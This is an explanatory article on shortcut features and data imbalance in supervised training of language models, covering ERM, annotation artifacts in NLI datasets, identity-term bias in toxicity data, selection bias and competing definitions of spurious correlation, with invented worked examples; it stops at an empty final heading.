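# Data imbalance and shortcut features in supervised training of language models

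## What are shortcut features, and how are they related to data imbalance?

Supervised training is the standard way to fit a language model to a task with known answers, such as sorting online comments into toxic and harmless ones. Developers collect texts that people have labelled with the right answers and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. The labels do not record why an answer is right, so the model can learn to produce it from any property of the text that happens to accompany it, such as sentence length or a single word. Such a property is a shortcut feature if it predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes the label correct, and it can stop predicting the label when the data change.

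The usual training procedure is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given *n* training examples with texts *x* and labels *y*, ERM looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

The loss ℓ increases as the model's output moves away from the label. The average loss weights every example equally and doesn't depend on how the model produced its outputs. A model can therefore lower its average loss by using a feature that predicts the label in most of the training examples, whether or not that feature predicts the label in other data.

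Much of the research on shortcuts in text uses the task of natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch" and leaves open whether "Some puppies are running to catch a stick".

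These sentences come from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how its 570,152 pairs were collected by showing crowd workers a photo caption and asking them to write one hypothesis per label. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, which extends the approach to 433,000 examples from ten genres of written and spoken English. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) describes CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, 450,000 of which are also labeled with the identities they mention.

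### A worked example

Take an invented dataset of 1,000 NLI pairs, with the labels reduced to two for simplicity.

| | Negation word in the hypothesis | No negation word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Not a contradiction | 40 | 460 | 500 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The rule "negation means contradiction, no negation means no contradiction" doesn't compare the two sentences, yet it labels 200 + 460 = 660 pairs correctly, or 66%, where a blind guess would get 50%. It mislabels all 40 non-contradictions that contain a negation word and all 300 contradictions that don't.

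A trained model would probably learn more than this crude rule. Suppose it learns to compare the sentences correctly, but still answers "contradiction" whenever it meets a negation word. It now gets 960 pairs right and misses only the 40 non-contradictions with negation. Suppose a second model pays no special attention to negation words and gets 90% of pairs right in every cell of the table. The model with the shortcut has the higher average accuracy, 96% to 90%.

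Negation words are a real case of a shortcut feature, and *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses them as its standard example for text. In crowdsourced NLI data, words such as "never" are correlated with the contradiction label because of annotation artifacts, which are patterns left by the way workers wrote the examples.

### Why a test from the same source misses it

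Developers normally set aside a random part of the data and test the model on it. Such a test is in-distribution: texts and labels occur together with the same probabilities as in training. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, write this condition as

$$P_{\text{train}}(X, Y) = P_{\text{test}}(X, Y)$$

and point out that the test set then shares the biases of the training set. Another 1,000 pairs from the same source would fall into the four cells in roughly the same numbers, and the model with the shortcut would score about 96% again. A million pairs would not help either, as long as the proportions stayed the same. An out-of-distribution test breaks the equality. With 250 pairs in each cell, the bare negation rule drops to 50% and the model that had scored 96% drops to 75%, while its rival stays at 90%.

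Researchers had seen this pattern many times and under many names, including the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to answer questions but relied on the questioners' facial expressions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) grouped these cases under the term "shortcut learning". It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on in-distribution tests but fails on out-of-distribution ones. A shortcut feature is the property that the rule depends on.

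Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position. At least three rules fit the original pictures: the shape of the object, its position, and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller than stars). Adding more pictures with the same arrangement, however many, would not show which rule was intended. People know that "stars" and "moons" refer to shape, but the training set does not contain that information.

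Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, add a distinction that is easy to lose. A spurious correlation is a fact about the data: a statistical link between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the task. A shortcut exists only once a model bases its decisions on that link. A dataset can thus be full of spurious correlations that a given model does not use. (What makes a correlation spurious is itself in dispute, and a later section takes that up.)

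### Three kinds of imbalance

The classes are perfectly balanced in the 1,000-pair example and nearly balanced in the real corpora. Bowman and colleagues balanced theirs by asking every worker for all three kinds of hypothesis, and *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) describes MultiNLI as balanced across its three labels. So when people blame shortcuts on imbalance, they must mean something other than unequal class sizes.

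Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, offer a way to take the notion apart. They treat an input *x* as made up of core features, which represent the label, and attributes *a*, which do not. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

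The first factor is the legitimate evidence, which they assume stays the same between training and testing. The middle factor measures how much more common the attribute is with this label than in general. The last factor is the frequency of the label itself. If we ignore the core features, the middle factor for the negation word in the example is 0.40/0.24 and the last is 0.5, which multiply to 0.83. This matches the table, where 200 of the 240 pairs with a negation word are contradictions.

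Class imbalance is part of the last factor. *A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance* (Henning, Beluch and colleagues, 2022) defines it as one or more labels being considerably less frequent than others. If 900 of 1,000 pairs were non-contradictions, a model could reach 90% accuracy by always predicting non-contradiction, without using any features. Accuracy on imbalanced data mostly reflects performance on the majority class, but in many applications the minority class is the one that matters. For example, a hate speech detector is built to find hateful posts, which are rare.

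Attribute imbalance means that a value of some feature is rare overall, whatever the label. Only 24% of the hypotheses in the example contain a negation word. If these were spread evenly, with 120 in each class, negation would not help predict the label, so there would be no shortcut to learn. The model would still see few negated sentences and might handle them badly as a result. Yang and colleagues expect the model to be less confident on rarer attribute values, and they attribute this to the middle factor in Bayes' theorem. But that factor equals exactly one when the feature is independent of the label, so any harm in that case must come from the scarcity of examples.

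Feature-label imbalance means that a feature occurs more often with one label than with another. In the example, 40% of the contradictions contain a negation word, compared with 8% of the other pairs. Yang and colleagues classify this as "spurious correlations" if the link is absent from the test data. This is the kind of imbalance that creates a shortcut feature. The next table shows each kind separately, again with 1,000 invented pairs.

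| Dataset | Contradictions (with negation) | Others (with negation) | Negation rule scores | Always "not a contradiction" scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance only | 100 (50) | 900 (450) | 50% | 90% |
| Attribute imbalance only | 500 (120) | 500 (120) | 50% | 50% |
| Feature-label imbalance only | 500 (400) | 500 (100) | 80% | 50% |
| The worked example | 500 (200) | 500 (40) | 66% | 50% |

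Real datasets usually mix these. In an extreme case, which Yang and colleagues call attribute generalization, the test data contain a value of the feature that never occurs in training.

How much of each kind of imbalance a dataset has depends on how it is measured. For classes and attributes, Yang and colleagues use normalized entropy, which equals 1 when all values are equally frequent. For the link between feature and label, they use normalized mutual information, which runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (perfect correlation). In the worked example, normalized entropy is 1 for the classes and about 0.80 for the negation feature. The normalized mutual information between the two is only 0.12, even though five out of six negated pairs are contradictions. Mutual information is an average over all examples, so a word that is absent from most of them adds little to it, however strongly the word predicts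 one label. This may be why Yang and colleagues list MultiNLI under attribute imbalance alone, while Sagawa and colleagues treat the same dataset with the same negation words as a standard example of spurious correlation, though both descriptions can be true.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy hid the problem in the example, but the individual cells of the table showed it at once. A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of a chosen feature, so each cell is a group. Two labels and two feature values make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

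$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} \; P(\text{prediction is correct} \mid \text{group } g)$$

This measure reverses the ranking of the two models from the worked example. The model with the shortcut drops from 96% to 0%, while the other stays at 90%.

Sagawa and colleagues applied the measure to MultiNLI. They split the examples into six groups, according to which of the three labels each had and whether its hypothesis contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The smallest group, entailments with a negation word, had only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs. They then trained BERT, a pre-trained language model, with ordinary ERM. Its test accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group. On the training data, its accuracy was at least 99.9% even on the worst group, so it had fitted nearly all of the rare examples but generalized poorly to new ones.

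One would expect a 17-point gap from a model that relies on negation words, but the gap does not prove that this model does. The model might also do badly on a group of 1,521 examples just because the group is small, which would be an effect of attribute imbalance rather than a shortcut.

For CivilComments, the features are mentions of demographic identities. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for changes between training and test data, splits the comments that mention each identity into toxic and non-toxic groups. It reports the model's lowest accuracy across the resulting 16 groups. If that accuracy is close to the average, the model is not treating the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity.

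Worst-group accuracy can reveal a shortcut only if somebody has named the feature first. It also captures only one kind of error. On some of the datasets that Yang and colleagues examined, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. They consider this alarming for uses such as medical diagnosis.

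### Causal and non-causal information

Nothing in the counts themselves marks the negation word as illegitimate. The meaning of the two sentences predicts the label, and so does the word. What separates them is a claim about causes, and researchers often express such claims in a causal graph, a diagram of variables in which an arrow means "directly causes". The simplest graph for a labelled text has four variables:

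$$N \rightarrow T \leftarrow C \rightarrow Y$$

The text *T* contains causal information *C*, which determines the label *Y*, and non-causal information *N*, such as style, function words or irrelevant attributes. (*C* and *N* correspond to the core features and attributes of *Change is Hard*.) Because no arrow leads from *N* to *Y*, changing *N* without changing *C* does not change the correct label. In NLI, *C* is what the two sentences assert and how the assertions relate. The word "never" contributes to *C* through what it negates, but its mere presence belongs to *N*.

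In this graph, *N* and *Y* are independent. If they correlate in a dataset, the graph is missing something, and the correlation could come from any of three sources.

Two variables can correlate because the first causes the second, directly or through other variables. *C* correlates with *Y* for this reason, so a model that relies on *C* is using the right feature.

Another is confounding, where a common cause, the confounder, affects both variables although neither affects the other. In SNLI, the request to write a contradiction can be a confounder. It leads the worker to write something that conflicts with the caption, which determines *C* and, through it, the label. It may also lead the worker to use "not" or "nobody", which is part of *N*. Steinmann and colleagues note that many machine learning papers use "confounder" to mean the shortcut feature itself, and advise keeping the term for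 the common cause.

The last source of the correlation is how cases are selected for the dataset. Suppose a team finds its toxic comments by searching for a particular word and draws its harmless comments at random. The word will then predict toxicity in the team's data, even if it is no more common in toxic comments than in others on the site.

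## How do sampling and annotation put misleading correlations into a dataset?

Crowd workers wrote the SNLI hypotheses, so the wording depends on how people respond when asked for a true, uncertain or false sentence.

### Writing to fit a label

One caption in the corpus describes a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that there are "at least three people" on the dock. The neutral one adds that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking any money. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) traces each hypothesis to a habit among the workers who wrote them. To write a true sentence, workers made the caption vaguer by removing gender or number. To write one that might be true, they added a purpose, and to write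 a false one, they negated something.

If workers do this often enough, a model can predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by training fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses without their premises. Whether one sentence follows from another depends on both, so the real task can't be done this way. The classifier still labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it reached 53.9% for genres that also occur in the training data and 52.3% for other genres, against a baseline of about 35% for both.

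To find the words responsible, they computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{class}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{class})}{p(\text{word})\; p(\text{class})}$$

PMI is zero if the word and the label are independent, and positive if they occur together more often than they would if independent. In the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, 20% of the pairs are contradictions with a negation word. If the two were independent, the share would be 24% × 50% = 12%, so the ratio is 1.67 and the PMI is log₂ 1.67 = 0.74. A word that occurs only once gets the highest possible PMI with whatever label it accompanies, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before computing the ratio, which brings the PMI of rare words close to zero.

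| Label | Words tied to it | Probable habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, at least, various | Replace a specific word or number with a general one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, popular, first, favorite, because | Add a plausible detail, cause or purpose |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, nothing, sleeping, naked, cat | Negate, or name something that cannot be true at the same time |

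"Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" probably appears because so many of the photos show dogs. None of these words is very frequent, so the classifier's 67% accuracy must come from many small annotator habits rather than one or two give-away words.

Hypothesis length also predicts the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, which suggests that some workers wrote entailed hypotheses just by deleting words from the premise.

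Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into "easy" pairs, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" pairs, which it had misclassified. The best of the three full NLI models they retrained scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap is some evidence for this, but pairs without give-away words may also be harder for other reasons. The model also seems to have used the premise a good deal, since it scored 72.7% on pairs where the hypothesis alone misleads a classifier. Artifacts don't make the label of any individual pair wrong. The hypothesis about the woman not taking money does contradict the caption, and the problem is how often contradictions are worded that way.

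Workers may have shared these habits because they saved effort. The two-dogs example in their instructions may also have influenced them. Its entailed hypothesis contains "animals" and "outdoors" and drops the number, and its neutral hypothesis adds a purpose ("to catch a stick"). Gururangan and colleagues think it likely that this example primed the workers. The match is striking but not conclusive, because "outdoors" is also an obvious thing to write about a photo of dogs in a field.

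Language models are a useful comparison with human annotators because they don't get bored or rush. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three models from 2023 (GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b) almost exactly the instructions that the SNLI workers had received. BERT trained on the resulting hypotheses, without the premises, reached between 86% and 96% accuracy, compared with 72% on the human-written SNLI. The models' wording was less varied than people's. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's training hypotheses, which include roughly 44,500 contradictions. Of Mistral's hypotheses that contain "There", 99% are entailments, and the entailed sentence in the instructions begins with the same word.

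So artifacts can arise without any wish to save effort, and the format of the request probably explains some of them. The comparison is weaker, though, because the models learned to write from human text that may have included SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak found little word overlap between the models' hypotheses and the human ones for the same captions, which is evidence against copying, but a model could have learned the human writers' habits without reproducing their sentences.

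### Few writers and shared examples

One annotator's habits matter more when that person writes a large part of the dataset. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied MultiNLI and two multiple-choice question datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Based on the shares they report, five of the 132 CommonsenseQA workers wrote about 70% of its questions, while the five most active MultiNLI workers wrote about 22% of that dataset.

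In one experiment, researchers put the worker's identifier in front of each example and fine-tuned BERT as usual. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The CommonsenseQA gain is small enough to be chance (p ≈ 0.12), but the MultiNLI gain is not. MultiNLI workers wrote hypotheses for every label, so the identifier alone should barely help predict the label. It presumably helps because the same words point to different labels depending on who wrote them.

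A model may not need the writer's identifier if it can recognise the writer from the text. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to predict which of the five most productive workers wrote an example, or "other" if none of them did. On CommonsenseQA, its F1 scores for those five workers were between 0.76 and 0.91 (F1 combines precision with the share of a writer's examples that the model finds; 1 is perfect). On MultiNLI, the scores were below 0.5.

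Geva and colleagues also tested models on workers whose examples they had left out of training. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for five sets of five unseen workers was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. Results on CommonsenseQA were mixed and varied greatly between runs. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell by at most 5 points and sometimes rose. To check whether some workers simply wrote harder questions, they moved 10% to 30% of a productive worker's examples into the training set, keeping its size constant. If the questions were just hard, this should have changed little. Accuracy on the rest of that worker's questions rose by 10 to 20 points in both question-answering datasets and hardly at all in MultiNLI. Difficulty is therefore an unlikely explanation for the question-answering results, although part of the gain could come from subject matter if a worker often wrote about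 the same topics.

Annotators pick up shared habits from the instructions they are given, and recruiting more annotators does not remove those habits. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) compared the instructions for 14 datasets, most of them for question answering, with the data that workers produced. On average, the most common word pattern in a dataset's sample questions appeared in 72.7% of those samples and 60.5% of the collected examples. In QUOREF, a dataset about working out what pronouns and other expressions refer to, some form of "What is the name" opens 36% of the samples and 57% of the training questions.

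Parmar and colleagues ran a small survey to test whether annotators repeat one kind of question because of the sample questions in their instructions or because the task naturally calls for it. They asked graduate students in natural language processing to write questions about how long events last, with or without samples. "How long" questions made up 68% of those written with samples and 38% of those written without. For the QUOREF task, "What is the name" questions made up 32% with samples and 8% without. Only ten people took part, but the survey is direct evidence that the samples cause the repetition.

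These figures measure how often a pattern occurs, not whether it predicts an answer. They show what the previous section called attribute imbalance, which need not create a shortcut. The effects on models are consistent with this. On DROP, a dataset of numerical questions, a model trained only on questions with the dominant pattern scored 75.7 F1 on test questions with the pattern and 31.8 on the rest. After training on all the data, it scored 76.0 and 78.9, so the gap disappeared once the model had examples of the other questions. On QUOREF, a gap remained even with the full training set (86.7 with the pattern and 73.1 without it, for the smaller of the two models tested).

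### Correlations that the source already contains

The comments in CivilComments were posted on a commenting platform that closed in 2017, and annotators only added labels. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), ten or more people rated each comment, and its toxicity score is the share of them who called it toxic. Researchers then turn the score into a yes-or-no label. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020), for example, counts a comment as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher. A comment sneering at books by women scores 0.83, and a comment asking why someone assumed that the nurses in a story were women scores 0. Both mention women, so the mention cannot be what makes the label correct.

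It predicts the label all the same. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* gives the share of toxic comments by the identity they mention:

| Comments that mention | Number | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| (all comments) | 1,804,875 | 8.00% |
| Women | 53,429 | 13.68% |
| Men | 44,484 | 15.03% |
| Transgender people | 2,499 | 21.29% |
| Heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.77% |
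| Homosexual people | 10,997 | 28.38% |

A comment that mentions homosexuality is about 3.5 times as likely to be toxic as the average comment, though more than 70% of such comments are harmless. A model trained with ERM can lower its loss by raising the toxicity score of every comment that contains such a mention. This pushes harmless comments that were already near the threshold for flagging above it.

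*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) had earlier described the same problem in comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early models gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the test comments are toxic, and if the training data are similar, somewhat more than half of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic. "Black" was hardly more common in toxic comments than elsewhere (0.7% and 0.6%), and "bisexual" was rarer in them. The size of the correlation evidently depends on the word and the site, as one would expect if it reflects who argues with whom there and not what the words mean.

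*Nuanced Metrics* lists three possible sources of the correlation: the platform's users, the raters who label the comments, and the way comments were chosen for labeling. Users may attack some groups more than others, in which case even a complete collection with perfect labels would contain the correlation. Raters may react to the identity term itself. With ten raters and a cut-off at 0.5, one extra vote is enough to change the label of a comment with a score of 0.4 to toxic. The sampling was also uneven, since only some comments have identity labels and a model preselected part of these because they seemed likely to mention an identity. The 8% and the 28% therefore come from somewhat different samples. We can't tell from the percentages alone how much each source contributes, so we don't know how much better raters would help, since they would not remove a correlation that comes from the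 users.

### Selection can create a correlation from nothing

Selection can also produce a correlation that exists neither in the source nor in anyone's habits. Suppose half of all comments are toxic (*C*), half contain a certain keyword (*N*), the two properties are independent, and the label *Y* equals *C*. A team exports every comment that users reported for toxicity or that a filter caught for containing the keyword. If users report all toxic comments and no others, the export contains exactly the comments with at least one of the two properties.

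| Toxic (*C*) | Keyword (*N*) | Label (*Y*) | Share of all comments | Share of the export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | toxic | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| yes | no | toxic | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| no | yes | harmless | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| no | no | harmless | 1/4 | 0 |

On the site, the keyword says nothing about toxicity. In the export, every comment without the keyword is toxic, because it had no other way of getting in:

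$$P(Y = 1 \mid N = 0,\ \text{kept}) = 1 \qquad P(Y = 1 \mid N = 1,\ \text{kept}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The correlation between *N* and *Y* goes from 0 to −0.5. A model trained on the export can learn that the absence of the keyword signals toxicity, and it will then flag harmless comments on the site that lack the keyword. All the labels are correct, and collecting a larger export with the same rule would not remove the correlation.

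In a causal graph, *C* and *N* both have an arrow into a new variable *S*, which records whether the case enters the dataset:

$$C \rightarrow S \leftarrow N$$

Restricting the data to cases with *S* = 1 makes the two causes correlated. The direction of the correlation depends on the rule. In the previous section's keyword-search example, the word predicted toxicity, whereas here it predicts the opposite.

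*Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) suggests that selection bias during dataset preparation may cause the artifacts in NLI as well. Although workers write the sentences themselves, a worker who thinks of several and submits one is still making a selection.

### Bias and the size of the dataset

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) builds a mathematical model on this idea. The model starts with an unbiased pool of examples with two labels, in which half of the examples that contain a given word have label 1 and half have label 0. A person draws an example from the pool. If it contains the word and has label 0, the person rejects it with probability *r* and draws again. Any example the person doesn't reject goes into the dataset.

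Out of every two examples with the word, one has label 1 and always survives. The other has label 0 and survives with probability 1 − *r*. Among the examples with the word that reach the dataset, the share with label 1 is therefore

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

The share does not depend on how common the word is. It is one half without rejection and rises to 1 as *r* does. The keyword export is the extreme case, with *r* = 1. The feature there is the absence of the keyword, and the rule rejects every harmless comment without the keyword, so all the remaining comments without it are harmful.

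In the invented NLI data, 200 of the 240 pairs with a negation word are contradictions. Setting 1/(2 − *r*) equal to 200/240 gives *r* = 0.8, so workers would have had to discard four out of five non-contradictions with negation, leaving 40 out of 200. Gardner and colleagues offer rejection as a first approximation to the result of many different biases, and do not claim that people work this way. For the pairs without negation, the model predicts an even split of 380 to 380, but the table has 300 contradictions and 460 others because the classes have to balance overall.

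Even without any bias, the observed share $\hat{p}$ would rarely be exactly one half. To tell bias from chance, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test statistic:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0 (1 - p_0) / n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of examples that contain the word and $p_0$ is the share expected without bias. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so *z* counts how many such deviations separate the observed share from the expected one. For the 240 pairs with negation,

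$$z = \frac{0.833 - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25 / 240}} \approx 10.3$$

Chance would practically never produce this. (The choice of one half for $p_0$ rests on the assumption that no single word should predict a label, which Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, treat as just one of several competing definitions of a spurious correlation.)

Putting the formula for *p* into the one for *z* shows what happens as a dataset grows. On average,

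$$z \approx \sqrt{n} \cdot \frac{r}{2 - r}$$

so for a fixed bias *r*, *z* grows with the square root of the number of examples:

| Pairs with negation | Contradictions among them | Share | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20 | 83% | 3.3 |
| 240 | 200 | 83% | 10.3 |
| 2,400 | 2,000 | 83% | 32.7 |
| 24,000 | 20,000 | 83% | 103.3 |

The share stays at 83% in every row. More data from the same process makes the bias easier to detect but no smaller, and a model can exploit it equally well at any dataset size. The abstract of *Competency Problems* states that realistic datasets "increasingly deviate" from the unbiased ideal as they grow, which is true only in the sense that more words pass the test.

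The threshold determines how many words the test flags. Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI with $p_0$ = 1/3, since there are three labels. Testing 28,000 words at the usual thresholds would produce many false alarms, so they divided their permitted error rate of 1% by the number of words, which in effect requires a *z* of about 5. With only 24 pairs, the negation word in the table would fail that test despite its strong bias. A very common word can pass with a tiny bias. At *r* = 0.02 the share is 50.5%, which 240 examples could not distinguish from chance, but with a million examples *z* is again about 10.

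This is why the test flags many more words in SNLI than PMI does. When the labels are balanced, PMI depends only on the share, so it would be 0.74 in every row of the table, and it highlights words like "nobody" that nearly always accompany one label. The two words with the highest *z* for the neutral label are "for" and "to", which are very common and favor that label only slightly. They fit annotators' habit of adding a purpose. A high *z* is evidence that a bias exists but gives little indication of its size, so a dataset builder needs both *z* and PMI.

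Small biases still seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI one word at a time as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. On average, the model assigned the label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the high-*z* words. One-word inputs are unnatural, as they acknowledge, and a model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

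Adding annotators can reduce biases that adding examples cannot. If one worker avoids negation in non-contradictions and another avoids it equally in contradictions, their biases cancel when their examples are pooled. Gardner and colleagues expect the overall bias to approach zero as workers are added, provided that the workers' biases are unrelated. This fits what Geva and colleagues found in MultiNLI, where 380 workers contributed and individual writers mattered least. However many workers are added, the biases they share do not cancel, whether these come from society, ordinary word frequencies or instructions that all of them have read, such as the example "There are animals outdoors".

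## Which correlations should a model ignore?

Gardner and colleagues chose a test that flags any word that predicts a label, including both "cat" in an SNLI hypothesis and "amazing" in a film review. Most people would want a model to ignore "cat" but would be less sure about "amazing". In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other, but machine learning researchers rarely use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. Far more often, researchers object to a correlation because it fails on new data (44% of papers), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%) or is one that a person would not use (18%). Some papers give several reasons.

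The reasons for using or ignoring a correlation can conflict. Bell and Wang give the example of the link between identity mentions and toxicity, which can hold on new data and still do harm when a model relies on it.

### No single word should predict the label

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position. In a language understanding task with two labels, they assume that

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

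for every single feature $x_i$, such as the presence of a word. Their reason is that the meaning of a text lies in how its words combine. "Amazing" can appear under a negation, in a metaphor or in a sarcastic remark, so a competent reader does not judge a review by that word alone. They accept that "amazing" mostly accompanies praise in real reviews, and that a system built only to sort reviews should make use of this. Their assumption is meant for people who want to know whether a machine understands language.

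If a site's reviewers like pizza and one writes "The pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label. On this view, both correlations are spurious.

The argument is hard to limit to single words. Schwartz and Stanovsky give a toy training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. No single word predicts the label, but a model can memorize the pairs and will then get "not very good" wrong. If a feature is spurious whenever some context can reverse its effect, then word pairs and most longer phrases are spurious too. Gardner and colleagues concede that their definition of a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary.

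### Predicting the label and affecting it

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects to putting "pizza" and "amazing" in the same category. A reviewer could easily dislike pizza but would be unlikely to use "amazing" as a criticism. "The movie was amazing" is also positive, whereas "The pizza was greasy" is not.

He makes this precise with a small grammar that generates sentences from a food, a verb and an adjective. The grammar first picks the food and the sentiment together. "Pizza, positive" and "sushi, negative" each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. It then picks the wording. A positive sentence has a plain verb and a positive adjective ("was amazing") with probability β₊, and otherwise a negated verb and a negative adjective ("wasn't disappointing"). A negative sentence has a plain verb and a negative adjective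 with probability β₋, and otherwise a negated verb and a positive adjective ("wasn't amazing").

In the causal model that goes with the grammar, the verb and the adjective determine the sentiment label, and the food has no effect on it. If each part of the grammar always produces the kind of word it stands for, the probability of a positive label given one feature is

$$P(+ \mid \text{pizza}) = \frac{1+\alpha}{2} \qquad P(+ \mid \text{negated verb}) = \frac{1-\beta_+}{2-\beta_+-\beta_-} \qquad P(+ \mid \text{positive adjective}) = \frac{\beta_+}{1+\beta_+-\beta_-}$$

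The table gives these probabilities for a few invented settings.

| α | β₊ | β₋ | Given "pizza" | Given a negated verb | Given a positive adjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 50% | 20% | 83% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Does changing the feature change the label? | | | Never | Always | Always |

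A feature is uninformative alone if its column shows 50%. The label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing only that feature never changes the label. Neither property implies the other. In the top row, "pizza" predicts the label well, although replacing it with "sushi" would never change the label. When both β values are 0.5, no word alone predicts the label, yet replacing "was" with "wasn't" reverses the sentiment of every sentence.

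Only that evenly balanced setting satisfies Gardner and colleagues' assumption. People would have to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was amazing", and a larger grammar would add more such conditions. Eisenstein concludes that natural data will almost never meet these conditions, even if no annotator is biased.

He would concentrate on features like "pizza", which predict the label although changing them does not affect it. He argues that these correlations are also the most likely to fail elsewhere, because word frequencies vary between sources more than word meanings do. This argument defends "amazing" less well than it seems to, because how strongly a positive adjective predicts the label depends on how often people negate, which is also a frequency. In the table, that predictive strength ranges from 90% to 50%. A model that relies on "amazing" and ignores the verb can therefore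 fail on new data too, even though "amazing" is a legitimate feature.

Eisenstein's criterion requires a causal model, which cannot be inferred from the data alone. Someone has to know, for example, that the sentiment of a film review should not change with the names of the actors. Even the direction of causation is debatable. Eisenstein treats the text as the cause of the label. This fits an annotator who reads a review and then rates it, but a reviewer may form an opinion before writing.

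The criterion also treats the verb and the adjective alike, because changing either reverses the sentiment. Yet researchers have long considered negation in NLI a standard example of a shortcut.

### Necessary and sufficient features

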